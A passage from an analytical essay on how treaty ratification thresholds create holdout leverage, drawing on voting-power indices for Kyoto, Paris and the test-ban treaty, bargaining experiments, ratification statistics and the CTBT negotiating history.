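Russia scored so low because the calculation treats each country's ratification as a coin toss. On Le Tensorer and Merlin's weights, the countries other than the United States and Russia have about 48 per cent of emissions, so those that ratify account for 24 per cent on average. Adding the United States raises the total to 59 per cent, which meets the threshold without Russia. Adding Russia instead raises it only to 41 per cent. Russia is decisive only if the other ratifiers' share is unusually low when the United States has ratified, or unusually high when it has not. The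 United States, by contrast, can bring almost any coalition of ordinary size over the threshold.

Le Tensorer and Merlin took their weights from a UNFCCC emissions database, so their emission shares differ from the official ones. The database includes Ukraine (4.93 per cent), Lithuania, Croatia and Slovenia, none of which had reported in time to appear in the official list. Adding them raises the total and lowers every other country's share.

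Four of their entries, for the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Switzerland and Luxembourg, also look about ten times too small. They give the Netherlands 15,963 gigagrams of carbon dioxide, for example, whereas the official list gives 167,600. Correcting the four entries would lower the US share further, to about 34 per cent.

The discrepancies probably matter little for the United States and Russia, because their official shares are only about a point higher, but they affect whether Japan counts as indispensable. On Le Tensorer and Merlin's weights, the countries other than the United States and Australia exceed the threshold by 8.0 points. Japan has 7.8 per cent, so the rest could just reach the threshold without it. On the official weights, which had legal force, they could not.

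### The test ban: 44 equal vetoes

The CTBT's entry into force depends only on the 44 Annex 2 states. They can form about 17.6 trillion coalitions, but only the coalition of all 44 is sufficient, so each state is decisive only when the other 43 have ratified. On both the Banzhaf and the Shapley–Shubik index, states outside Annex 2 have no power and each Annex 2 state has 1/44 of it, about 2.3 per cent, whether it has a nuclear arsenal or a single research reactor.

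Each of these 44 states can block the treaty, but its 2.3 per cent share of voting power does not reflect that. Any rule that treats the 44 states alike gives each the same share, even one that requires only a simple majority.

Coleman's measures do distinguish these rules. Under the actual clause, each Annex 2 state's power to prevent action is 100 per cent, while its power to initiate action is practically zero, because it can complete only one of the trillions of insufficient coalitions. If any 40 of the 44 were enough, 149,986 coalitions would be sufficient and each state would be decisive in 123,410 of them, so its power to prevent action would be 82 per cent.

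No state would be indispensable, although that figure still sounds close to a veto. It is high because most of the sufficient coalitions contain exactly 40 states and fail if one leaves. In practice, a treaty with 43 willing states could enter into force without the last one. A ratifier is indispensable only if its power to prevent action is exactly 100 per cent. A state with 82 or even 99 per cent may have no leverage if nearly everyone else is willing.

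### Paris: three states needed to block

Listing the groups of states that could have blocked the Paris Agreement requires no assumption about how likely each state is to ratify. To block the emissions condition, the states that stayed out had to account for more than 45 per cent of total emissions. China, the largest emitter, accounted for 20.09 per cent on the UNFCCC list, so no single state could have blocked the agreement alone.

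China and the United States together accounted for 37.98 per cent of emissions, which left 62.02 per cent for everyone else, about 7 points above the 55 per cent threshold. Russia, with 7.53 per cent, was the only other individual state large enough to remove that margin. These three, with 45.51 per cent between them, were therefore the only group of three states that could have blocked the agreement. If the EU acted as one, it could have taken Russia's place, giving a blocking group with 50.06 per cent.

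China, the United States, India and Japan could also have blocked entry into force without Russia or the EU, since together they had 45.87 per cent of emissions. Any blocking group without China needed at least five members, even with the EU counted as one: the United States, the EU, Russia, India and Japan.

Under Kyoto, the United States and Russia could together block entry into force, because they had 53.5 per cent of the counted emissions. The United States and Japan, with about 44.7 per cent, fell just short of a blocking share. Once the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Russia became indispensable. Under Paris, a US refusal would have left 82.1 per cent of emissions available, 27.1 points above the 55 per cent threshold. No other state had a share that large, so none would have gained a veto.

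The difference comes from counting every party's emissions, which halved the US share and let China, India and other large emitters substitute for the United States.

The Paris weights were also somewhat arbitrary because they used emissions from different years, including 2000 for India, 2005 for China and 2013 for the United States. The UNFCCC warns against using the total for anything except the entry-into-force clause. With all other figures unchanged, China and the United States could have blocked the agreement by themselves if China's reported emissions had been at least about 12.2 billion tonnes, instead of 7.5 billion. More recent data for a fast-growing economy might therefore have changed which groups could block the agreement.

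Before Paris, Le Tensorer and Merlin had calculated the effect of such a rule for a possible successor to Kyoto, with emissions from 1995 and a quota of 55 per cent. The United States had 22.68 per cent of the Banzhaf power, less than half its figure under Kyoto, and China had 13.68. (With more than 180 parties there are far too many coalitions to list, so they used an approximation. At higher quotas it sometimes gave a power to prevent action above 1, which is impossible, and they capped those values at 0.9999.)

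They also found that the United States had a power to prevent action of 0.90, although it held only 19.22 per cent of emissions and the other countries could easily have reached 55 per cent without it. The figure is high because the calculation again treats each country's decision to join as a coin toss. Under that assumption, most sufficient coalitions barely pass the quota, and few would still meet it after losing 19 percentage points.

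Le Tensorer and Merlin warn that with a quota above 65 per cent, the United States and China have too much blocking power for a proposal to succeed without their consent. Taken literally, this is overstated. Le Tensorer and Merlin's own weights give the rest of the world 66.7 per cent, and any quota up to 80.8 per cent could have been met if only the United States had stayed out. The warning is realistic only if many other countries also stay out.

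### What the indices leave out

Critics object that these calculations ignore what states want. The indices are called *a priori* because they use only the weights and the quota. They give a government that has campaigned for a treaty the same chance of staying out as one that has denounced it, and they ignore alliances unless the researcher merges allies into a single player.

In the five-player version of Kyoto, Russia's chance of being decisive depends heavily on how likely the others are to ratify, even with the same clause and weights. If each of the other players independently has a 50 per cent chance of ratifying, Russia is decisive 25 per cent of the time. If each of them, including the United States, has a 90 per cent chance, that falls to about 10 per cent, because the treaty usually enters into force without Russia. If the United States is certain to refuse and the other three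 each have a 90 per cent chance, it rises to 81 per cent.

This makes it hard to accept Le Tensorer and Merlin's suggestion that the voting rule was probably responsible for Kyoto's slow ratification. They attribute half the voting power to the United States, which never ratified, yet the Protocol entered into force without it. Russia, to which they attribute 9 per cent, became indispensable because the United States refused to ratify. The rule made this possible, but the index did not predict the refusal.

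The defence of the indices is that they deliberately measure the rule and leave out the politics. Negotiators must agree on a clause years before they know who will win the next elections or what a legislature will reject. A measure based on current preferences would go out of date with the next change of government, whereas the quota and the weights stay fixed. An index can also reveal effects of a clause that are not obvious from its wording, such as that Kyoto's Article 25 gave the United States a larger share of the power than of the emissions.

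This is a fair defence of using the indices to compare draft clauses, but a weaker reason to treat every coalition as equally likely. Equal likelihood is also an assumption about behaviour, and usually a poor one for states that have spent years negotiating a treaty together. Choosing the players also involves political assumptions. Counting the EU's members as one player cut the US share by more than nine points, even though the clause was unchanged.

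A more useful way to assess holdout leverage is to remove one plausible refuser at a time and see which of the remaining states become indispensable. In 1997, applying this test to Kyoto's official weights would have shown that a US refusal gave Russia and a united EU each a veto, and that losing less than half a percentage point more would give Japan one too.

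## Experiments and surveys on thresholds and holdouts

In a laboratory, experimenters set each participant's gains and costs, so they can tell whether an indispensable participant has turned down a deal that would have benefited them. Researchers can't tell this about a state from ratification records.

### Groups that chose their own threshold

In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (2011), McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund had groups of six people vote on a threshold and then decide whether to join an agreement. They later published the study as *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015). In the simplest version, everyone began each round with 10 units of money. If enough people joined, each member paid 10, and each payment gave all six people 4.5. Someone who paid alone would lose 5.5, but three members would each gain 3.5.

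In half the groups, every payment produced this benefit, so the total was highest if all six joined, which left each with 27. In the other half, only the first three payments produced it, so the total was highest with an agreement of three, which left each member with 13.5 and each outsider with 23.5. If all six joined, each had 13.5, because the other three payments produced no benefit.

Participants had 60 seconds to vote for a number from one to six, and could see the others' current choices and change their own. The most popular number became the threshold. Participants then had another 60 seconds to join or decline. Their decisions were final, and they could see how many others had already joined or declined, so each participant knew when a refusal would defeat the agreement. Every group played 20 rounds.

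| | All six payments produce benefits | Only the first three do |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient threshold | 6 | 3 |
| Votes for the efficient threshold | 61.1% | 43.1% |
| Rounds in which the group adopted it | 71.7% | 49.2% |
| Success rate once adopted | 95.4% | 47.5% |
| Rounds with an agreement of any size | 85.0% | 47.5% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 87.5% | 68.7% |

Groups that adopted a threshold of six, which required every member to pay, reached it in 82 of 86 rounds, although any member could have blocked the agreement. This fits Harstad's argument that being pivotal pushes a state to join if nobody can pay it to do so. Participants could not demand money for joining, so they gained nothing by refusing. The result is good evidence that a unanimity threshold stops free riding, but the experiment did not test whether an indispensable party would hold out for payment.

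Results were much worse when three members were enough. The simplified version of Carraro and colleagues' model that McEvoy and colleagues tested predicts that self-interested players will choose the efficient threshold and then meet it. But 27.1 per cent of the votes went to a threshold of six, which would waste three payments. Groups that adopted a threshold of three missed it in 31 of 59 rounds. In 18 of those failures, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for that threshold.

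McEvoy and colleagues explain this by aversion to inequality. In their model, a member's satisfaction falls by α times the average amount by which the other five are ahead. With three outsiders each 10 ahead, that average is 6, so joining is worth 13.5 − 6α, compared with 10 if the agreement fails. Anyone with an α above about 0.58 would rather block the agreement. Such a person might still vote for a threshold of three in the hope of being one of the outsiders.

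The refusals may also have been tactical. Groups stayed together for all 20 rounds, so a participant could sacrifice 3.5 in one round to make the others take their turn at paying in the next. Governments that negotiate with each other repeatedly could use the same tactic.

Earnings alone make the difference between the two conditions look smaller than it was, because even a group that never formed an agreement would have earned 37 per cent of the maximum in the first condition and 54 per cent in the second. Groups captured about 80 per cent of the possible gain over these baselines when all six payments counted, but only 32 per cent when three did.

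The experiment had no version without a threshold. McEvoy and colleagues compare their 87.5 per cent with figures of 22, 57.9 and 60.5 per cent from earlier experiments on coalitions without a threshold, but this is weaker evidence than a comparison within one experiment. They also had only 12 groups, so one or two stubborn groups could have changed the percentages noticeably.

Jacobson and Spraggon (2025), in *No Refund, No Problem*, tested a guarantee like the one a treaty threshold provides by refunding contributions when the total fell short. Automatic refunds raised average contributions only weakly. The guarantee may have mattered less because contributions in their game, like emission cuts, did some good even below the threshold.

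### One buyer who needs every seller

Experiments framed as land purchases come closer to the holdout problem, because sellers can refuse an offer in the hope of a better one. Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of the Holdout Problem in a Multilateral Bargaining Game*, ran six versions that varied the bargaining procedure, the number of rounds and the cost of delay. Holding out was common in all the procedures and profitable on average. Both sides began more aggressively when they had several rounds to bargain, but less so when delay cost them money. Nearly all the negotiations with several rounds ended in a deal.

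*Who's Holding Out?* (Winn and McCarter, 2016) reviews this and similar experiments. When the parties could negotiate over several rounds, failure rates ranged from 0 to 41.4 per cent and averaged 8.7 per cent. Sellers usually asked for more than their property was worth to them, and even non-binding requests tended to raise the price they were offered. But most of these experiments gave sellers a cost of selling instead of a value from keeping the land, so they could earn something only by getting a high price. This probably encouraged them to hold out.

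In *Holdout*, Collins and Isaac (2012) found that holdouts could reliably cause large losses. In their experiment, one buyer needed all four sellers and had 12 minutes to make private offers, while everyone could exchange messages. When sellers discussed a joint strategy, most of their messages were about the order in which to sell, particularly who would go last. Buyers kept less of the surplus when information was public, at least if each sale was final regardless of the others.

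Sellers who wanted to bargain last may have been mistaken. Bargaining theory predicts that the last seller does best when the buyer pays each seller immediately. But in a separate experiment with two sellers, complete information and no cost of delay, any advantage under immediate payment went to the first seller, and most participants preferred to bargain first. An experiment with two sellers is a limited test, but the prediction should hold even with two.

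### Low offers and false holdouts

A seller who rejects an offer may be bargaining, or may value the land more than the money. In *A Behavioral Model of Multilateral Bargaining and Holdout*, Swope, Schmitt and colleagues distinguish strategic sellers from sincere ones, who accept any offer above a fixed minimum. A buyer should offer more if they think a refusal was sincere, but may do better to repeat the same offer if they think it was strategic.

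Winn and McCarter's experiment had one buyer and two sellers, each of whom knew only their own valuation. The buyer could make new offers over several rounds, but delay reduced everyone's earnings. Neither sale was binding unless both sellers accepted.

Suppose the buyer values the pair of plots at 300, and each seller's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 60 to 150. The sellers' valuations never total more than 300, so the sale is always worth making. With only one round, the buyer's most profitable offer in the model is (300 + 60)/3, or 120 per plot. Each seller accepts that with probability two-thirds, and the deal needs both sellers, so it fails more than half the time even though neither is bargaining strategically. A higher offer would succeed more often but leave the buyer with less.

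Winn and McCarter compared this arrangement with two others. In one, the buyer could purchase a less valuable substitute plot from somebody else. In the other, the buyer could force a sale through eminent domain, at a price that depended partly on how much each side spent on a legal contest.

| Condition | Surplus lost | Sellers rejected a profitable offer | Buyer's final offer was too low |
|---|---|---|---|
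| Both plots needed | 18.1% | 22.6% | 60% |
| Substitute available | 11.5% | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Compulsory purchase | 18.6% | 4.3% | – |

An offer is too low here if it was below the one that would have maximised the buyer's profit. By this standard, buyers caused much of the delay themselves. A treaty could fail in the same way if its supporters offered a state less than the real cost of ratifying and then blamed it for holding out.

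Compulsory purchase stopped most of the strategic refusals but saved nothing overall, because the parties spent money on the legal contest and some buyers took land that was worth more to its owners than to them. Governments have no equivalent power over a state that refuses to ratify.

### Competition and conditional contracts

The substitute plot reduced delay by 35.7 per cent and almost eliminated failed deals, although it was worth less to the buyer than the original pair. This supports the prediction that even a clearly second-best fallback weakens a holdout.

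Competition between equal sellers worked even better. *The Holdout Problem and Urban Sprawl*, by Cadigan, Schmitt and colleagues, studied how the number of sellers affects land assembly. Winn and McCarter report that when a buyer faced three sellers but needed only two, all 64 groups reached a deal, after an average of 1.85 rounds. Each round of delay cost them 10 per cent of their earnings. In a 2012 experiment by Parente and Winn, a computerised buyer also needed two of three plots and made one take-it-or-leave-it offer per round. Only six of 768 possible deals failed.

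In treaty terms, these buyers had slack of one seller, so no seller was indispensable.

Results are less consistent for conditional contracts, under which no sale takes effect unless all do. In the two-seller experiment that found an advantage in going first, unconditional contracts increased delay and the likelihood of failure. But Collins and Isaac found that conditional contracts had no significant effect on the buyer's share of the surplus. Sellers also colluded more under them, perhaps because they could divide the money more equally. Winn and McCarter's participants lost 18.1 per cent of the surplus even though every offer was conditional.

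A newer idea is to pay those who consent if the deal then fails. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) describes an experiment by Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas in which owners who agreed to sell received a bonus if too few others did. Without the bonus, an owner who expects the deal to fail gains nothing by agreeing, so universal refusal can persist. The bonus makes agreeing the better choice for that owner. By the second half of the sessions, it had raised sales by 35 per cent, and groups met the threshold nearly twice as often.

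The buyer in this experiment did not need every owner to sell, and owners who refused could earn more if the others sold. The bonus therefore addressed a problem closer to free riding than to a single state's veto. A fund that rewarded early ratifiers if a treaty failed might work similarly for governments that were only waiting for others to ratify. It would do little to change the position of a state that opposed the treaty, because that state could refuse the bonus.

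### How far the results apply to governments

When experimenters change one rule and keep the payoffs the same, they can attribute the difference in behaviour to that rule. Winn and McCarter's comparison of their three conditions is strong evidence of this kind. It is harder to say how large the effect would be among governments, because the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, and each decided alone. None had to persuade a legislature, and none could ask for a trade concession in return for agreeing.

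Experimenters can take a tenth of everyone's earnings for each extra round of bargaining, whereas a government that dislikes a treaty may lose nothing by waiting for years. Participants bargained harder when delay took less of their earnings, so the low failure rates in these experiments probably understate the failure rate for treaties.

Fairness could matter more or less outside the laboratory. A government might accept rivals' free riding if the treaty still left its country better off, or it might fear that voters would punish it for accepting it.

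### What climate delegates wanted

*Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (Kesternich, 2016) reports a worldwide survey of delegates to the UN climate negotiations on which thresholds they preferred for a future treaty. Delegates from small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour a high minimum number of members. Delegates from industrialised countries preferred a small club of the largest emitters. Those from countries in transition wanted a low emissions threshold, which would let the treaty enter into force without them.

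This last preference is hard to explain if those countries hoped to get something in return for ratifying, since a low threshold would make them easier to do without. It fits the free-riding models better. Small countries may like a high required number of ratifications because theirs then count as much as anyone's. But delegates may have answered with their negotiating positions in mind. A government that says it wants a low threshold could also still use its leverage if it later became indispensable.

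## Statistical studies of ratification behaviour

Depositaries publish the date of every ratification, so researchers can look for patterns in thousands of government decisions. Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa (2022), in *The Participation Dilemma*, survey such studies of environmental treaties. The dominant method is survival analysis, also called duration modelling, which estimates how likely a state that has not yet ratified is to do so at any given time. Researchers usually report results as hazard ratios. If democracies have a hazard ratio of 2, a democracy that has not yet ratified is about twice as likely as a comparable autocracy to do so in the next month.

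### Whether thresholds attract ratifications

If governments hesitate because they doubt that others will join, a threshold should encourage them to ratify. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, makes this argument for multilateral treaties in general. Bellelli and colleagues describe Leinaweaver's 2012 comparison of 55 regional and global environmental agreements, in which those with precise targets and thresholds tended to attract more ratifications.

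Few treaties without thresholds are available for comparison. In the list that Harstad cites, only nine of 297 environmental treaties had none, and at that rate Leinaweaver's sample of 55 would include about two. The result may therefore depend on very few treaties, unless the sample was unusual or the study defined thresholds more narrowly.

Negotiators also choose thresholds with ratification in mind. In *Contesting an International Environmental Agreement*, Cole, Lake and Zissimos model a treaty's threshold and the depth of its commitments as determined together, in the face of domestic resistance. If negotiators set high thresholds where they expect wide support, the thresholds will seem to attract ratifications that would have come anyway. If they set high thresholds where free riding is most tempting, a threshold that encourages ratification may seem to discourage it. A regression can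 correct for these differences between treaties only if researchers have measured them.

The timing of ratifications within a single treaty would be better evidence, because the text stays the same. If states ratify because they are pivotal, ratifications should speed up as the threshold nears and slow down after entry into force. If they ratify to keep up with their trading partners, there is no reason for a slowdown. But researchers usually add up other states' ratifications, weighted by trade, distance or diplomatic ties, and estimate how a government responds to the total. This does not separate the two explanations. (Some states do join when they can no longer be pivotal, as Australia did under Kyoto.)

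The economist Ulrich Wagner used this approach in a 2016 study of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases. Bellelli and colleagues report his finding that states' responses to each other's ratifications shortened the average time to ratify by 12 per cent, or 208 days. The main reason was trade. The protocol restricts trade in these gases with states outside it, so each new member increased the trade that states lost by staying out, whether or not the treaty had reached its threshold.

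### How one state's ratification affects others

*The power of one country to influence treaty ratification* (Grabmeier 2019), a university press release, summarises a study by researchers at Ohio State University and elsewhere that estimated how countries influenced each other's ratification of 198 environmental agreements from 1972 to 2000. One state's ratification sometimes made another less likely to join, but much more often made it more likely to. In the study's model, Russia would have had only a 40 per cent chance of joining the UNFCCC if the United States had not acted. In the model, the United States also influenced Nigeria, Thailand and Uruguay, which had no especially close ties to it.

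Studies disagree about how neighbours' ratifications affect a state's own decision. In the Ohio State study, states were less likely to ratify after others on their continent had done so, which the researchers attribute to free riding. But Bellelli and colleagues cite their own earlier study of 258 agreements, in which a state's probability of ratifying rose by as much as 80 per cent if all its neighbours ratified. They also cite a study of Kyoto in which trading partners mattered but neighbours did not. Influence is hard to identify from ratification dates alone because the same summit or disaster may prompt several governments to ratify at similar times.

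The UNFCCC example is also weak evidence about holdouts, because that convention required hardly any costly action. The US refusal to ratify Kyoto may have discouraged Russia by example, but it also gave Russia bargaining power by making its ratification necessary for the protocol to enter into force. An estimate of how the refusal changed Russia's probability of ratifying would mix the two effects.

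### Domestic hurdles

Some states ratify late because ratification is difficult at home. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, studied 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000. They paired each country with each treaty open to it and recorded, year by year, whether it had ratified. Countries were less likely to ratify if their constitutions required a legislative supermajority, or if the treaty was "hard", meaning it had precise obligations, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes.

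A treaty's obligations, monitoring and enforcement may not affect participation equally. According to a survey by Bellelli and colleagues, a 2013 study of about 200 agreements examined these features separately and found that tighter obligations reduced participation, while stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. The survey also cites a study of the Kyoto Protocol, which found that countries were less likely to ratify when more people or institutions could block ratification at home.

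*An opportunity cost theory of US treaty behavior* presents statistical evidence that the Senate's limited time delays ratification or prevents it completely, even for treaties with enough support. A concession from another country would do little to relieve this shortage of time.

### Whether hard ratification brought better terms under Kyoto

A government may be able to use its difficulty ratifying a treaty at home to win better terms, by telling other governments that its legislature will reject anything less generous. Political scientists call this a two-level game, because the government must satisfy both its foreign counterparts and those who can refuse ratification at home. In *The Kyoto Protocol*, McLean and Stone tested two of the theory's predictions, that states where ratification was harder received more generous emission quotas and that more generous quotas made ratification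 more likely.

McLean and Stone measured how generous a state's quota was by subtracting its projected emissions from the amount the quota allowed. Canada, for example, emitted 428.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990 and had a quota of 94 per cent of that, or 403.1 million tonnes. It would have to cut any projected emissions above this level, but would have a surplus to sell if its projection was lower. They did the calculation for the original 1997 quotas and again for the looser terms agreed at Marrakesh in 2001.

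They then used information available in 1997 to predict how long each state would take to ratify. States with longer predicted delays did not receive significantly better quotas. In separate duration models covering 1997 to 2003, the quotas had no significant effect on when states ratified. The results were similar using actual emissions from 1997 and 2001 instead of projected emissions.

Relations with the EU explained much more. The table gives their hazard ratios for states with emission limits and the implied effect on time to ratification.

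| Characteristic | Hazard ratio | Implied time to ratify |
|---|---|---|
| EU member | 36.3 | 22% shorter |
| EU candidate approved for talks in 1997 | 22.2 | 19% shorter |
| EU candidate approved for talks in 1999 | 21.6 | 19% shorter |
| Parliamentary system | 8.3 | 13% shorter |
| Government one point further right on a seven-point scale | 0.27 | 9% longer |

The hazard ratios look enormous because the chance of ratifying rises steeply with time in the fitted model. A hazard ratio of *h* multiplies the time to ratify by *h*^(−1/*p*), where *p* measures this steepness and is about 14.7 here. A ratio of 36 therefore shortens a five-year wait by about 13 months. This effect is still substantial, but the fifteen EU members ratified together, so their ratifications are closer to one decision than to fifteen independent ones.

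McLean and Stone argue that EU governments put a common position ahead of domestic politics because this gave them more influence abroad. Countries seeking to join had even less freedom, since they had to ratify every environmental agreement the EU was party to and the EU could refuse to admit them. Poland had a quarrelsome parliament but ratified in 2002, after its environment minister spoke of the political benefits for European integration.

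In the quota regressions, candidates' terms were about 300 million tonnes worse than those of otherwise similar states. But every candidate with a quota was post-communist, so the comparison is mainly with Russia and Ukraine, which had unusually large surpluses. The 300 million tonnes is the gap between states rather than the emissions cut that candidates had to make, which averaged 35 million tonnes in McLean and Stone's predictions. Poland had a predicted surplus of 20 million tonnes.

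They also claim that Poland had to surrender its surplus to the EU, citing a 16.5 per cent cut that the European Commission made Poland apply to its planned allocation for 2005 to 2007. This does not show that Poland gave up its Kyoto surplus, because Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008 to 2012.

The researchers' evidence against the two-level theory is weaker than they suggest. They tested the effect of predicted delay on quotas only in a sample of 133 countries. They entered zero for the nearly 100 countries that had no quota, but those countries provide no evidence on whether difficult ratification brought a better quota. The smaller regressions covered only states with quotas and left out predicted delay.

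The United States still fits the theory poorly. It had perhaps the most obvious domestic obstacle, a Senate resolution passed before the Kyoto conference, yet by McLean and Stone's figures it accepted a required cut of 1.27 billion tonnes, far more than the average state. European negotiators took the resolution for a bargaining tactic, so the threat of refusal may not have been credible. Even if a legislature really would refuse to ratify, its opposition brings no concessions when the other side thinks the government can win it over.

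Even a clear link between favourable terms and ratification would not have proved that states held out for them. *Cooperation by Treaty* (2016) argues that states able to influence a treaty's terms have more reason to ratify it. Such states might obtain favourable terms during negotiations and then ratify willingly.

### Russia and the missing holdouts

McLean and Stone chose Russia as a case study because it seems to contradict the finding that Kyoto's terms did not depend on the difficulty of ratification. Russia delayed, threatened to let the Protocol fail, and ratified only after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO).

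Russia had leverage because the remaining states could not reach the 55 per cent threshold without it, not because its legislature was difficult. President Putin's party held a majority in the Duma, the lower house, and he could obtain ratification when he wanted it. The statistical result concerns domestic hurdles, so a state could still gain leverage from the threshold itself.

The regressions would also have missed the main concession to Russia, EU support for its WTO membership, because they measure only emission quotas. The duration data end in 2003, before Russia ratified, so the models code Russia as a state that had not joined. Russia's target did become more generous after the US refusal, rising from 100 to 105 per cent of 1990 emissions once forest credits were included, but the average target rose almost as much, from 96.6 to 101 per cent.

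McLean and Stone conclude that Russia was less of an exception than it seemed, because the EU gave it an incentive to ratify, as it had with Poland. This stretches their explanation. Poland ratified because the EU could refuse it membership, whereas the EU made Russia an offer because it needed Russia's ratification.

They suggest that larger countries received more generous quotas because the threshold made their participation necessary, but no variable in the regressions identifies indispensable states. The threshold was based on emissions, yet in the same regressions states with higher emissions received less generous quotas. Adding a variable for indispensability would help little, because the estimate would rest on Russia and Japan alone. After the United States and Australia stayed out, only those two and Germany had enough emissions to be individually indispensable, and Germany ratified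 together with the rest of the EU.

Larger samples don't remove this difficulty. Spilker and Koubi's 162 countries and 220 treaties could form up to 35,640 pairs, but probably very few involve an indispensable state. When a treaty needs only a set number of ratifications, and more states than that are eligible, no state is indispensable unless many others refuse. An average over all these pairs could be close to zero even if the few indispensable states obtained large concessions.

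Researchers can identify some inducements to ratify from treaty texts. Bellelli and colleagues report that treaties offering financial or technical assistance to developing countries are more likely to attract ratifications. But such assistance is usually open to a whole group of countries, whereas a holdout may receive a private promise on trade or security that no ratification database records.

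Even complete negotiating records might not show what a state needed to ratify. In *The Limits of Information Revelation in Multilateral Negotiations*, Cope and Morrow model what governments are willing to disclose and find that states will reveal how they would trade one issue against another, but not the minimum terms they require for ratification. Negotiators therefore cannot always tell a state that needs a concession from one that would ratify without it, and neither can researchers who study the same statements later.

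## The nuclear test ban: a treaty that needs 44 named states

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature on 24 September 1996. By 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it. It has never entered into force because Article XIV requires ratification by all 44 states listed in Annex 2, and nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.

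*Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) records that the treaty had 148 ratifications at the end of 2008 and that nine Annex 2 states had yet to ratify. The total has since risen by 31, but nine Annex 2 ratifications are still missing because Indonesia ratified in 2012 and Russia later withdrew its ratification.

### How the negotiators arrived at a list

The Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that decides by consensus, negotiated the treaty from January 1994. The delegations were mainly concerned with eight states. These were the five nuclear powers recognised by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States), and India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and were able to build nuclear weapons. Most delegations wanted all eight to join eventually, but disagreed about whether the treaty should enter into force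 without them.

Johnson followed the talks from Geneva for a group of British organisations, after campaigning for a test ban at Greenpeace. She thinks the final clause was a mistake, but her history sets out the alternatives in detail. The table's last column applies each alternative to the ratifications in place in 2026.

| Proposal | Ratifications required | Met in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Any 30 states | Yes |
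| Australia and Indonesia | Any 60 | Yes |
| India, August 1996 | Any 65 | Yes |
| Sweden, 1993 | 40, including the five recognised nuclear powers | No, three of the five are missing |
| United States, 1995 | A list that a conference could waive after two years, if the five had ratified | No, three of the five are missing |
| Iran, February 1996 | 65 of 68 states with nuclear technology | No, at least six are missing |
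| Australia, February 1996 | All members and observers of the Conference on Disarmament, with a waiver conference after two years | Only with a waiver |
| Britain, March 1996 | The five, India, Israel and Pakistan | No, six of the eight are missing |
| Chair of the talks, 20 June 1996 | States hosting certain monitoring stations or, after five years, any 75 states | Yes, unless a conference of ratifiers had voted against it |
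| Article XIV as adopted | The 44 states in Annex 2 | No, nine are missing |

The negotiators argued mostly about India, but every proposal that required all five nuclear powers to ratify would have failed even if India's ratification had not been required. That includes the American waiver plan, which the United States would now be blocking. This comparison assumes that governments would have behaved the same way under a different clause, which is doubtful. For example, the Senate might have been more willing to approve a treaty that was about to enter into force without the United States, as it was with the chemical weapons treaty in 1997.

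Johnson, in *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, names Russia, Britain, Pakistan and Egypt as the loudest advocates of a strict list. China also insisted on one. Egypt wanted to bind Israel, Pakistan wanted to bind India, and China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Britain's motives puzzled other delegations because neither India nor Israel obviously threatened it. Its ambassador, Michael Weston, once explained that a strict clause would reassure Pakistan enough to sign, and that India would then hate being alone outside the treaty, but neither country signed.

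On 28 May 1996 the chair, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, issued a draft whose entry-into-force clause required ratification by the 37 states that would host a main seismic station or a radionuclide laboratory in the treaty's monitoring system. He later said he had meant this as a placeholder. Russia and China had told him they would reject any draft without a strict clause, and he feared having to start again. But Russia promptly said it was satisfied with the clause and treated it as final, and China and Pakistan endorsed it.

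Ramaker tried to loosen the clause on 20 June by proposing a fallback. If the listed states had not all ratified after five years, 75 ratifications by any states would be enough. Any ratifier could ask for a conference, which could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds majority, and a ratifier that disagreed could postpone its own obligations. China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain rejected the proposal immediately, and the governments that preferred a flexible clause did not fight for it. Johnson thinks the proposal might have worked if it had appeared in the May draft.

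At a bad-tempered meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly told the Indian ambassador that her country was "wriggling on the end of a hook". The Mexican moderator then asked each delegation whether it could accept the strict clause. Only India said no, but most delegations seem to have thought the question was whether they had instructions to oppose the clause. President Clinton raised the matter with the British prime minister at a summit in Lyon that week, and Weston received new instructions to be more flexible, but they came too late. Ramaker presented the text with the list of 44 on 28 June.

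### Why the list runs to 44

In March 1996 the British delegation suggested requiring ratification only from states that had nuclear facilities and were not already bound by treaty to forgo nuclear weapons. These were the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Japan and South Africa feared that grouping those three with the five would legitimise their nuclear status. Some of the five disliked sharing their special position, while Israel feared more pressure from its neighbours if it appeared on such a short list.

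The negotiators therefore looked for neutral criteria that would still include all eight. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), they settled on three. The first was membership of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, a date chosen because the conference had admitted new members, including Israel, the day before. The second was a place on one of two published lists of countries with power or research reactors, which gave the choice some connection with nuclear testing. The third, formal participation in the conference's 1996 session, excluded Yugoslavia, whose legal status was in dispute.

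This spared the eight from being singled out, but it gave 36 other states a veto. Three of those states, Egypt, Iran and North Korea, are now among the nine whose ratifications are missing. All three belonged to the NPT at the time, so they had already promised not to build the weapons they would be testing. North Korea later withdrew and began testing. Carlson (2019), a former director of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, points out in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that 35 of the 44 are non-nuclear members of the NPT, and that making entry into force depend on them adds little.

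### India's objection

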